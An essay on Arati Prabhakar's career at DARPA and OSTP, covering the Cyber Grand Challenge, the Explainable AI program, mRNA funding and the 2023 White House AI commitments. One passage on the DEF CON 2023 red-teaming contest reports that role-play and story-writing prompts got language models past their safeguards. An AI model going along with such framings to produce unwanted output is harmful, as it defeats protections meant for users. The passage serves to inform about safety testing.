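# Arati Prabhakar: DARPA director from 2012 to 2017 and White House science adviser on AI from 2022 to 2025

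## Prabhakar's career and her direction of DARPA, 1986 to 2017

Arati Prabhakar is an American engineer who has spent much of her career deciding how the US government funds research. From July 2012 to January 2017 she directed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. From October 2022 to January 2025 she directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and was President Biden's science adviser. Her record matters to AI policy because she held the White House post when ChatGPT made AI a presidential concern. Harry Booth wrote in TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024) that Biden's executive order on AI might not have happened without her. Judging such a claim requires knowing which decisions a person in her posts makes and which are made by others.

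### How DARPA and OSTP work

DARPA has almost no laboratories or researchers of its own. It pays companies, universities and other organizations to do the research, in programs that typically run for three to five years. An expert from industry, a university or elsewhere in government manages each program. Prabhakar told the Senate Appropriations Committee, in her *Statement by Dr. Arati Prabhakar* (2014), that program managers usually stayed three to five years and that the turnover kept bringing in people with fresh views.

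Her fullest description of the method is a 2021 paper for the Federation of American Scientists, *How to Unlock the Potential of the Advanced Research Projects Agency Model*. A program manager spends six to twelve months designing a program around a list of questions from George Heilmeier, a DARPA director of the 1970s. The manager must explain, without jargon, what the program is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in the approach and who would care if it worked. The manager must also give the risks, the cost, the duration and the midterm and final "exams" that would show success. The agency's leaders use the same questions to decide whether to approve the program.

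DARPA then publishes a call for proposals, and teams compete for contracts. *Autonomous Diagnostics to Enable Prevention and Therapeutics (ADEPT)* (2014), a typical award notice in SAM Daily, reports that DARPA gave $2,836,315 to CureVac, a German biotechnology company, under one such call. After the award, the program manager sets milestones. For a large system, these are design reviews and tests at rising levels of maturity. For more basic work, they may be a first-of-a-kind laboratory experiment or a performance target that gets harder each time. The manager speeds up work that is going well and redirects or stops the rest.

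Program managers begin the handover long before a program ends. They invite potential adopters, such as military services, companies or regulators, to reviews and demonstrations, and sometimes pay for them to run their own trials. Many are skeptical at first, and according to Prabhakar, a program succeeds only when they change their minds and are ready to fund the next step themselves.

The director asks Congress for the budget, creates offices, recruits program managers and approves programs. She does not usually invent a program, choose its contractors or run its tests. Credit is also hard to assign because programs last about as long as directors do, so a new director spends the first years overseeing a predecessor's programs and leaves many of her own to a successor. Prabhakar wrote the 2021 paper to persuade Washington to set up more agencies like DARPA. Ranka, another DARPA veteran,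 cautions in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* that every program manager would describe the agency differently and that it has "plenty of failures to criticize".

OSTP has far weaker powers than DARPA. It advises the president and coordinates science policy across the agencies that spend about $200 billion a year on research. It can call meetings, help draft presidential orders and press agencies to act, but it cannot regulate companies and has no research portfolio like DARPA's. In *How does this country do big things?*, Margonelli (2023) asked Prabhakar how the office could lead on AI without statutory power. She answered that its job was to get the White House to pay attention and then to supply "technical ground truth" about what AI can and cannot do.

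### From microelectronics to venture capital

Soon after earning a doctorate in applied physics from Caltech, Prabhakar came to Washington in 1984 on a fellowship at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. She worked on a study of microelectronics research while American chipmakers faced growing competition from Japan. The office had to stay neutral about conclusions, which did not suit her. *Biden picks former NIST and DARPA head Arati Prabhakar as science adviser* (Thomas, 2022) quotes an interview in which she recalled wanting "to pick a direction and go".

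DARPA recruited Prabhakar as a program manager in 1986. Her work included running its research on gallium arsenide, an alternative to silicon for making chips, and through it she saw how politically risky such work could be. In 1990 DARPA invested $4 million in a startup called Gazelle Microcircuits in exchange for access to its intellectual property. The deal headed off Japanese investment, but it went against President George H. W. Bush's opposition to industrial policy, and DARPA's director, Craig Fields, soon lost his job because of it. Prabhakar stayed and became the founding director of the Microelectronics Technology Office under Fields's successor.

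In 1993 President Clinton appointed her, at 34, to lead the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards and does not regulate industry. The administration also wanted NIST to support companies directly, and Thomas reports that by 1995 two programs for doing so took up more than half of its budget. The plans lost momentum after Republicans won control of Congress and proved hostile to NIST's parent department. She left in 1997 for Silicon Valley, where she was chief technology officer of the materials company Raychem, led the private laboratory Interval Research and, from 2001 to 2011, invested in semiconductor and clean-energy startups at U.S. Venture Partners.

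### Director of DARPA

Prabhakar returned to DARPA as director on 30 July 2012. The agency's budget fell by 20 percent in real terms between fiscal years 2009 and 2013, with a 9 percent across-the-board cut in 2013. She testified in 2014 that DARPA could afford fewer big demonstrations as a result, so some ideas never got far enough for anyone to tell whether they worked. On some hard problems, she said, it could pay only one team, leaving no alternative if that team's approach failed. Congress had just restored $199 million, bringing the budget to $2.779 billion. She was requesting $2.915 billion for 2015, less than a twentieth of the Pentagon's planned spending on research and development.

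DARPA's official biography of Prabhakar lists three priorities: rethinking complex military systems, making use of the rapid growth in information, and planting "new seeds of technological surprise" in fields such as mathematics, synthetic biology and neurotechnology.

The first priority addressed the complaint that weapons take decades to build while their electronics age in a few years. In a speech that Pellerin (2016) reported, Prabhakar said that upgrading one obsolete semiconductor component in the F-35 fighter cost half a billion dollars. She wanted systems made of parts that engineers could recombine and replace as technology advanced. She also warned that no new weapon would again provide the 20 or 40 years of advantage that stealth had, because private companies around the world now drove so much of the technology.

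DARPA's information projects under Prabhakar included software for sifting very large data sets and new ways of searching the web. In 2014 she used her authority as director to found a Biological Technologies Office. It brought together a biology portfolio that was already growing, with projects on brain-controlled prosthetics and the rapid development of vaccines and antibody treatments. Within three months of arriving at DARPA, she had already described the engineering of biology as a field where the United States might hold a capability for years that its adversaries lacked. *New Director Details Elements of DARPA's Future Success* (Pellerin, 2012) covers these remarks, which she made at a naval research conference. Prabhakar later said that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had been hostile to DARPA's work on infectious disease and the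 brain. In her view, NIH aimed to publish papers, while DARPA aimed to demonstrate solutions.

The best-known autonomous machine of her term was a ship. In 2024 she told Steven Levy of *Wired*, in an interview that Ben's Bites reprinted, that she had christened the first self-driving vessel able to leave port and cross open ocean with no sailor on board. She did not say that she had started the project, and she had not. The résumé that she gave the Senate Commerce Committee in 2022 has the ship under programs she "oversaw", a heading that mixes inherited work with work begun in her time. Among the more than 150 programs that she says DARPA launched under her, she names the contest in automated software defense, the Cyber Grand Challenge, but not the Explainable AI program. Other machine-learning and autonomy programs of those years were:

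- The self-driving ship, *Sea Hunter*: inherited, finished after her. DARPA began the program in 2010, she christened the ship in 2016, and the Navy took it over in 2018.
- LRASM, a long-range anti-ship missile meant to cope without GPS: inherited. It was well advanced by October 2012.
- XDATA, software for analyzing and visualizing huge volumes of data: inherited. DARPA announced it in March 2012 and released a public catalog of its tools in February 2014.
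- The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots: inherited as a plan and carried out under her. DARPA announced it in April 2012 and held trials in December 2013 and finals in June 2015.
- Memex, search tools for parts of the web that commercial engines miss: began under her, in 2014, with human trafficking as its first subject.
- The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, in which radios used AI to share scarce frequencies in real time: began under her in 2016, finished after her in 2019.

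### How to choose research, and what public money is for

Prabhakar explained how she thinks research should be chosen in *In the Realm of the Barely Feasible* (2020), an essay about Actuate, the nonprofit she founded in 2019 to try DARPA's method on health, climate, data privacy and economic opportunity. She begins with a goal and works back to the science. She says a program manager should look for a point where a new approach could set off a wider change, then pick a barely feasible goal, because long odds keep everyone else from trying. The work is then to reduce the risk. She used the phrase again in government, in the March 2023 White House op-ed *Let's Change What's Possible*, where she called for some public investments to aim at "bold, barely feasible goals" and gave Biden's cancer program as an example.

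She does not think discoveries become useful by themselves. Her favorite example is GPS. Two young researchers discovered the principle in 1957 while listening to Sputnik's radio signal, but locating a phone on a map also required decades and billions of dollars of military engineering, two presidential orders that opened the signal to the public, and companies to build the receivers. She told Margonelli that Americans put $200 billion a year into federal research for national purposes such as health, security and jobs, and "not just to make scientists happy".

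In Prabhakar's usual account, public money seeds an industry, whose research spending then overtakes the government's. She regarded this as healthy, but it created a problem with AI because private companies were building the leading models. She told Levy that the government was investing too little to ensure it got what it needed "for public purposes". DARPA's method offers limited help with this, since it gives the government influence over a technology mainly by paying for it early.

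Her essay drew sharp replies, which *Issues in Science and Technology* collected under the title *The Perils of Innovating on the Edge*. A political scientist at Drexel University described how students in an innovation course asked a guest speaker, the head of Philadelphia's homeless services, what it would take to solve the city's problem. The speaker answered that it would take money, since the staff already knew how to house people. The political scientist argued that many social problems need no breakthrough, and that Prabhakar had never addressed who should take part in choosing the problems and the remedies. A Carnegie Mellon professor argued that DARPA can set goals from the top because nearly everyone accepts national defense as a public good, whereas Americans do not agree in the same way about health or inequality. This is a serious objection to applying DARPA's model to social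 problems, because Prabhakar's strongest examples come from programs backed by armed services that might buy the results.

### Did DARPA make the mRNA vaccines possible?

Prabhakar's largest claim for DARPA concerns the COVID-19 vaccines that use messenger RNA (mRNA), molecules that cause the body's cells to produce a piece of the virus. In her 2022 résumé she wrote that DARPA "kick-started" the vaccine platform. In 2024 she made a stronger claim, telling Levy that the rapid development of the vaccines came out of the Biological Technologies Office and "never would have happened without the Darpa investment".

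In an independent study, *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) searched federal grant and contract records from 1985 on for money that went directly into the key inventions behind the vaccines. They found $337 million from before the pandemic. The Defense Department supplied $72 million of this, or 21 percent, through DARPA's programs. NIH supplied $116 million, and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, a federal agency that backs medical defenses against emergencies, supplied $148 million.

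DARPA's share was the smallest of the three, but it came early enough that "kick-started" is a fair description of the agency's part in turning the technology into products. DARPA funded vaccine development at CureVac and Moderna. The earliest human trial of an mRNA vaccine identified in the study tested CureVac's rabies vaccine and began in 2013, after that funding. The $148 million award, to Moderna for a Zika vaccine, came only in 2016.

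The claim "never would have happened" is much harder to defend. Funding totals cannot show what companies would have done without the money, and several essential steps had other sponsors. Canadian public funds supported the fatty particles that carry the mRNA into cells, and a group led by an NIH scientist worked out the form of the viral protein that the vaccines use. Lalani and colleagues also found no Defense Department development money before the pandemic for BioNTech, Pfizer's partner in the other successful mRNA vaccine. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Global Health & Human Rights* (2023) notes that BioNTech had funding from the German government, and *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* reports that the company raised $270 million from investors in 2018.

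The dates also limit how much of this work can be credited to Prabhakar. According to DARPA's *Adept/P3*, the agency began investing in this family of vaccines in 2011, a year before she arrived and three years before the Biological Technologies Office existed. The award of up to $25 million that Moderna (2013) announced in October 2013 came during her term, but also before she founded the office. Its stated purpose was to develop drugs that make the body produce antibodies.

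## Two AI programs at DARPA: automated software defense and explainable AI, 2013 to 2021

DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge from 2013 to 2016, entirely within Prabhakar's term as director, to learn whether machines could find, prove and patch software flaws without human help. The other program, Explainable AI (XAI), aimed to develop AI that could explain its decisions to users. DARPA planned it under Prabhakar, but the research started after she left.

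### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Mike Walker, the program manager, launched the contest in 2013. It followed the format of capture the flag, a game in which teams of hackers defend their own copies of a set of programs while attacking the other teams' copies. In this contest, each team entered a cyber reasoning system, a fully automatic program with its own hardware, and then could not intervene.

The organizers wrote small network programs for the contest and planted flaws in them. The programs were new to the machines, which received them only in compiled form, without the human-readable source code. Each machine had to keep its copies working, write patched replacements and prove that rivals' copies were vulnerable. In the final, a proof meant making a rival's copy crash in a controlled way or reveal a secret value.

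Most of the methods came from program analysis and did not depend on machine learning. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018) describes two that his company's machine combined. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones crash it. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values lead down each path through the code. Fuzzing ultimately exposed 67 percent of the flaws the machine found, often after symbolic execution had reached a promising part of the program.

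In a qualifying round on 3 June 2015, the machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. According to Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), the security company's machine found flaws in 65 of them and patched 94, but it finished ninth, when only seven could advance, because its patched programs ran too slowly. The company's tests had shown a median increase in processor time of 33 percent at worst, while the official figure was 76 percent. The machine officially scored 21.36, but by the company's measurements it would have scored 106 and come second.

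DARPA kept its measuring tools secret so that nobody could game them. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the organizers' account of the scoring, concedes that the secrecy left some teams with a wrong idea of what to optimize.

### How the final's scoring worked

Seven machines met in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the final, shows that it lasted 96 rounds and a little over nine hours. Davidson, in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, gives the score for each program in each round as:

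**100 × availability × security × evaluation**

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a copy lost functions or used too much time or memory. The security score was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in the copy that round and 1 if any did. The evaluation score was 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose copies the machine broke.

A machine earns 100 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.5, or 270 points, if its copy has an availability of 0.9, no rival breaks that copy, and the machine proves flaws in three rivals' copies. A machine that leaves the original program running and attacks no rivals earns 200 points if no rival breaks its copy and 100 if one does.

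Patching was risky because installing a replacement reduced availability to zero for one round. If a machine's copy of a program was under successful attack, the machine lost 100 points by installing a patch but could then earn 100 more in every later round. If nobody was ever going to break the program, the machine lost 200 points for nothing, and a slow patch kept lowering its score.

### Why Mayhem won

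Mayhem, from Brumley's Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. Xandra, from the University of Virginia and the company GrammaTech, took $1 million, and Mechanical Phish, from a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took $750,000. The table combines DARPA's published scores with figures from Davidson, a member of the Xandra team. The last column is the number of points each machine gained or lost through its defenses.

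| Machine | Total points | Availability rank | Security rank | Evaluation rank | Net effect of defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 1 | 6 | 6 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 2 | 1 | 4 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 4 | 3 | 3 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 6 | 4 | 2 | −17,197 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 3 | 7 | 7 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 7 | 5 | 5 | −24,690 |

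Mayhem came next to last in both defense and attack, but won because it rarely damaged its own programs. Competitors proved flaws in only 20 of the final's 82 programs, so most patches protected programs that nobody would have broken. Mayhem tested its patches before using them, and Brumley writes that leaving a flaw in place could be better than using a patch that slowed the program by more than 5 percent.

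This also explains how Mayhem won despite being inactive for about the last 30 rounds, when it was receiving the game's data too slowly to act. One of its builders wrote in *The machine triumphed in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that the team was "fairly sure" it had lost. But Mayhem's copies were still running, and each could earn up to 200 points a round. Mayhem had led Xandra by about 9,700 points with 30 rounds to go, and it lost only about 1,700 of that lead.

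By one estimate from the same scores, a machine that did nothing all day would have earned about 258,500 points and finished third. This estimate may be somewhat too high, since some attacks may have failed only because every rival had patched. Still, it suggests that the final was a weak test of automatic patching. The organizers had tried their own attacks on every patched program in the qualifier but not in the final, and Price and colleagues acknowledge that including those attacks might have shown the machines' patching abilities better.

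Prabhakar, who as director had the final say over programs like Walker's, spoke at the award ceremony. DARPA (2016) quotes her as wanting to "break past the reactive patch cycle we're living in today". But according to Price and colleagues, the best strategy under the final's rules was reactive, and a machine would have scored higher by patching only after a successful attack.

Mayhem then played human teams in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference held in the same city that week. Walker had predicted that any finish except last would be "shocking", and Mayhem came last of 15. It scored 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team just above it and 113,555 for the winner. Brumley notes that it was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. Davidson concluded that the machines had shown that fully automatic defense was achievable, sometimes fixing copies of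 famous real flaws in under five minutes, but had missed many others.

DARPA returned to the problem in August 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge, when Prabhakar was at the White House. The machines now used large language models alongside the older methods, and they worked on widely used open-source software instead of small programs written for a game. DARPA announced the results of the final in August 2025. The machines had found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They had also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. A team led by Georgia Tech won, and Trail of Bits came second, ten years after its slow patches had kept it out of the earlier final. The finalists released their systems as open-source software.

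### The plan for Explainable AI

DARPA formulated the XAI program in 2015, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). David Gunning, the program manager, presented it to prospective bidders on 11 August 2016, a week after the Las Vegas final. Prabhakar left DARPA in January 2017, before the research began that May, so all the findings came under her successors. The program ended in 2021.

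The program addressed a weakness of neural networks, which learn from examples and can be very accurate even when no one can explain a particular answer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) listed questions a user would want to ask such a system, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" The intended users included intelligence analysts deciding which of a system's alerts to pursue and operators deciding which missions to give a drone. The program aimed to give users "appropriate" trust, which includes knowing when to distrust the system.

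A chart in Gunning's slides showed the most accurate methods as the hardest to explain. It was labeled "notional", meaning that it illustrated an assumption and did not plot measurements. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes three strategies for improving explanations without losing accuracy.

Deep explanation changes or adds to a neural network so that it produces explanations. For example, researchers could adapt image-captioning methods to train a second network to explain the first one's output. The second strategy, interpretable models, uses methods that people can follow from the start, such as a Bayesian rule list, a series of if-then rules learned from data. Model induction leaves the original system unchanged. Researchers vary the inputs, observe how the outputs change and fit a simpler model to the pattern, as in a 2016 technique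 called LIME.

DARPA chose 11 teams to develop explainable systems. Five worked on data analysis, three on autonomous machines and three on both. Gunning had told bidders to expect $800,000 to $2 million a year per team. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation.

The evaluation plan had four conditions. In three of them, people would do a task using the new system with its explanations switched off, with full explanations, or with partial explanations. In the fourth, a control group would use a standard system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the first two conditions would isolate the effect of the explanations, and the control would show whether making a system explainable had reduced its performance.

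### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's DARPA presentation from July 2021, summarizes the results. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that gave only decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting explanations could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. In a Berkeley project on self-driving cars, letting users advise the system raised their trust much more than explanations alone did.

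The fact that people like explanations is therefore poor evidence that explanations help them. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* compared people working alone, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus an explanation. The predictions tended to make people more accurate, but the study found no conclusive evidence that the explanations made a meaningful difference.

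A study at Oregon State University, which had one of the 11 teams, shows why the results were so mixed. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people with no training in AI to watch an AI agent play a simple war game. The agent, which had learned by trial and error, controlled a tank in the middle of four areas. At each of 14 decision points, it had to attack an object in one of the areas. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies.

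The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One saw no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's predictions. A third saw reward bars, which split the agent's predicted score for each action into parts, such as points gained from destroying an enemy fort and points lost from hitting a friendly one. The agent adds up the parts and picks the action with the highest total. The last group saw both maps and bars.

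At each decision, participants guessed the agent's move before seeing it or any explanation. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group with none. Across all four groups, people who saw reward bars scored higher than people who did not, while the benefit of saliency maps fell just short of statistical significance.

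But the accuracy of the guesses varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. When the agent's choice was counterintuitive, every group could do worse than chance. On three of the 14 decisions, the people with both explanations were the least accurate and those with none were the most accurate. Some of the people with both tried to take everything into account, when a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy" would have given the right answer. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

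The team later summed this up as "no clear winner" and changed its approach. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, adapts the US Army's after-action review, in which people state what they expected to happen, what happened and why. The results suggest that how people use an explanation may matter as much as its content. Given the same explanations, users who followed the review procedure found more flaws in an agent's reasoning and raised fewer false alarms than users who did not.

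### Brittle agents and wrong mental models

The team led by the company Charles River Analytics ran into a more basic difficulty, because its agent had no general strategy to explain. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to play the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person. The agent seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment, and the team wanted to explain such moves by showing what it would have done if, for example, the enemy had been absent. They could not get a sensible explanation and began to suspect the agent itself. They tried removing enemies, moving the player and marking part of the board as already visited, and the agent's score plummeted each time. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations.

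In the team's final study, experienced players of the video game StarCraft 2 defended a base and could hand some of their troops to an AI. The researchers had built the AI to fail under specific conditions, in about a third of the attacks. Many players explained its behavior in human terms, saying that it was "scared of the big enemies". Some rejected correct explanations because they thought no person would fail that way.

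The explanations eventually worked, but it took a guided tutorial in which players read them aloud. Players became better at predicting when the AI would fail, used it more selectively and scored higher. Some positioned their own troops to keep the AI out of situations it handled badly. The researchers found no significant improvement before the players had seen explanations. These results are some of the program's best evidence that explanations can improve decisions, but the task was favorable because the researchers had planted failures that followed simple rules. A neural network's own failures may not follow any rule that a person could learn.

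### The case for moving beyond explanation

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) that the field should stop trying to explain opaque systems after the fact. Their central argument concerns the second, simpler model that usually produces such explanations. If it matches the original system completely, the original was never really opaque and needed no separate explanation. If it does not match, or nobody knows whether it does, users have no good reason to trust its explanations. They would rather have qualified experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, as scientists check one another's results. They also call for AI designed around particular groups of users, a firmer scientific theory of AI, and technical study of how models work internally.

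They hold DARPA partly responsible, because its program brought after-the-fact explanation into the mainstream and made models that are understandable from the start "somewhat of an afterthought". The complaint is fair about where the field went but less fair to the program's design, which included such models as one of its three strategies. The program also did not create LIME, which the paper gives as an example of what DARPA funded. LIME appeared in 2016, before the XAI program's research began.

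The best reply to the dilemma is that an explanation can be accurate without being complete. Oregon State's reward bars showed the actual numbers that the agent added up to choose a move, but not how its neural networks had arrived at each number. The bars also revealed that the agent expected penalties for hitting its allies even when it was attacking enemies, a flaw that nobody had planted. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars.

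Testing outputs also has a weakness, because it covers only the situations someone thinks to test. The Amidar agent did well under normal conditions, and its builders learned how fragile it was only because they tried to explain its behavior. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools can help developers find faults, but they criticize explanations meant to win users' trust. The XAI program's results give that criticism considerable support, since users liked explanations more consistently than they benefited from them.

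## The White House and the AI companies' voluntary commitments, 2022 to 2024

Prabhakar took over OSTP on 3 October 2022. The next day the office published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding 73-page statement of how to protect people from harmful automated decisions, such as unfair refusals of credit. The blueprint was the work of Alondra Nelson, the sociologist who ran OSTP before her and had spent months on it under the guidance of Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff. ChatGPT came out eight weeks after the blueprint. Prabhakar recalled in The Verge's *Biden's top tech adviser says AI is a 'today problem'* (2024) that AI had "hijacked" most of her first year, though "in the best possible way".

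### The ChatGPT demonstration

In March 2023 Prabhakar took a laptop into the Oval Office and showed Biden what ChatGPT could do. She gave her fullest account of the demonstration in the Levy interview that Ben's Bites reprinted. Biden had just given Bruce Springsteen the National Medal of Arts and joked about a lawsuit between Springsteen's home state, New Jersey, and his own, Delaware. Her team asked ChatGPT to explain the lawsuit to a first grader, then to write a Supreme Court brief for it, and then to write a song about it in Springsteen's style. They also generated a picture of Biden's dog, Commander, sitting behind the president's desk.

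Prabhakar recalled that Biden's reaction was "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." He already knew about AI, but this gave him direct experience of it, and she could then explain that such models are trained on data to make statistical predictions. She told TIME that he immediately turned to how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing and what the risks were. She told Levy that the main change in that period was in "his sense of urgency".

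*Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that Biden told his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, that they could not move at "a normal government pace". But it also describes months of meetings before the order, including two of Biden's science advisory council and two of his cabinet. Reed gave some credit to a Tom Cruise film about a rogue AI, which he had watched with the president at Camp David.

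Prabhakar's influence went beyond one demonstration, as she also co-chaired the science council, which met Biden in early April to discuss AI (Ambrose, 2023). But Reed had put AI on his list of technology problems in the administration's first days, so TIME's suggestion that the order might not have happened without her demonstration is doubtful, although she may well have hastened it.

### Who did what in the White House

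Politico's profile of Reed, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, gives the most detailed account of how the White House divided the work. Biden and Zients put Reed in charge of AI strategy, and he chaired a meeting of senior officials on AI that was scheduled three times a week. Prabhakar attended regularly, as did the national security adviser and the director of the National Economic Council. The main contributions in 2023 were:

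- Bruce Reed: his office worked with the companies to draft the voluntary commitments, and he led the work on the executive order.
- Jeff Zients: he worked with Reed to persuade companies to sign public pledges, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).
- Vice President Kamala Harris: she and Biden met the heads of four AI companies in May. In July she met labor, consumer and civil rights leaders, and she later gave a policy speech in London before Britain's AI safety summit.
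- Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary: she took part in Reed's meetings and joined Zients in hosting the second group of companies in September. Her department then carried out the order's reporting rules for AI developers.
- Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had joined the White House in 2021: he became special adviser on AI in June, according to Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024), and explained the order's testing requirements to the press.
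- Elizabeth Kelly of the National Economic Council: Reed called her a "driving force" behind the order, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.
- Arati Prabhakar: she explained the technology to Biden, co-chaired his science council and attended Reed's meetings. OSTP "helped craft" the order, in the words of Harvey (2024), in *Her job*.

None of these accounts shows Prabhakar negotiating the commitments. The White House announcement of the second round names Raimondo and Zients as hosts and does not mention her. In August 2023, an Associated Press (AP) interviewer asked her which commitments had been harder to get. In her answer, published in Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be*, she talked about the good fortune of having the leading companies in America and the limits that markets put on them, but did not describe any bargaining.

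Her part in the order is almost as hard to trace. She told Harvey that she was very proud of OSTP's work on AI, but no account identifies a provision that she wrote. Boak and O'Brien leave her out of their story of how the order was developed. Barack Obama also advised on it that summer and fall, and NBC News' *Biden quietly tapped Obama to help shape AI strategy* lists his contacts as Zients, Reed and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan.

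### The eight commitments

At the May meeting, the White House told the heads of OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic to come back in a month with ideas for rules. On 21 July 2023 it announced commitments from seven companies. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the commitments that mention particular models cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text defines that frontier by the examples of GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2, so those commitments did not cover the models people were already using.

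Under safety, the companies agreed to:

1. Red-team their models internally and with independent experts before major public releases. They would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and control of physical systems, models' ability to copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias.
2. Work toward sharing information with governments and one another about safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. They would set up or join a forum for developing common standards.

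Under security:

3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Companies would limit access to staff who needed it, store the weights securely and run a program to detect insider threats.
4. Encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, through prizes or contests or by adding AI systems to existing "bug bounty" programs, which pay people for finding flaws.

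Under trust:

5. Develop watermarks or records of origin for AI-generated audio and images, and tools to check whether a company's system made a given item. Text was not included, nor was content that people could easily recognize as artificial, such as an AI assistant's default voice.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, with its limitations, its effects on societal risks, the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.
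7. Prioritize research on societal risks, support their trust and safety teams, advance privacy and protect children.
8. Support the development of AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, along with training for students and workers and efforts to help the public understand AI.

The second commitment did not require companies to give test results to the government, though the executive order later required some developers to do so. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect.

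### The signers and the DEF CON test

The first seven signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered models more powerful than the signer's own best model at the time. Under the July 2023 wording, a company behind the frontier could have released one improved model after another without the commitments applying to them. Apple became the 16th signer in July 2024.

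Three weeks after the first announcement, outside testing had a large public trial at DEF CON, the conference where Mayhem had finished last against human teams seven years earlier. A community group called the AI Village hosted a red-teaming contest there with White House backing. Over several days, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models produce unwanted output, in more than 17,000 conversations. The organizers reported in 2024 that some of the most successful attacks, such as asking a model to play a role or write a story, were hard to tell from ordinary use. People could also get inaccurate answers by accident, through the background they included in a question. A filter that checks only for hostile requests would miss both problems.

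In mid-2024 Prabhakar told The Verge that the best current red-teaming practices were "not very good compared to the scale of the challenge" and that the field needed deep research. She also thought benchmarks revealed little about what happens when people interact with a model.

### How Prabhakar described the risks

In the August 2023 interview in Fortune, the AP asked her how realistic it was to make AI models explainable, then a priority of the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Prabhakar, who had led DARPA when it planned the Explainable AI program, answered that deep-learning systems are opaque by nature. She compared them to a medicine she took every day. She could not predict exactly how it would interact with her cells, but clinical trials had made drugs safe enough to use, and she wanted AI to reach the same point.

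The comparison makes a reasonable case for judging AI by evidence about its effects. But a clinical trial tests a fixed compound for a stated use, while people use a chatbot for many purposes and its maker can change it at any time. Prabhakar's remarks about red-teaming a year later suggest AI was still far from having an equivalent of the clinical trial.

She resisted ranking AI's dangers on a single scale. To the AP, she listed chatbots that users coax into explaining how to build a weapon, bias learned from human data, wrongful arrests of Black people after misuse of facial recognition, and the loss of privacy when someone combines scattered personal data. Speaking to Harvey, she added risks to jobs and civil liberties. When The Verge asked whether she believed uncontrolled AI could end humanity, she gave no estimate. She remarked on the irony of companies that warned of the end of the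 world while driving toward it. She then said fake nude images of women and girls were "a today problem" that required no further advance in AI.

In the interview, she said that capability and risk grow in three ways. The first is through more data and computing power. The second is through training on different kinds of data, such as biological, sensor or administrative records. The third is through building a model into a system that acts, such as a self-driving car or a missile. The July commitments mostly covered the first, because they applied to models that were more powerful overall. A specialized biology model could be dangerous without meeting that test.

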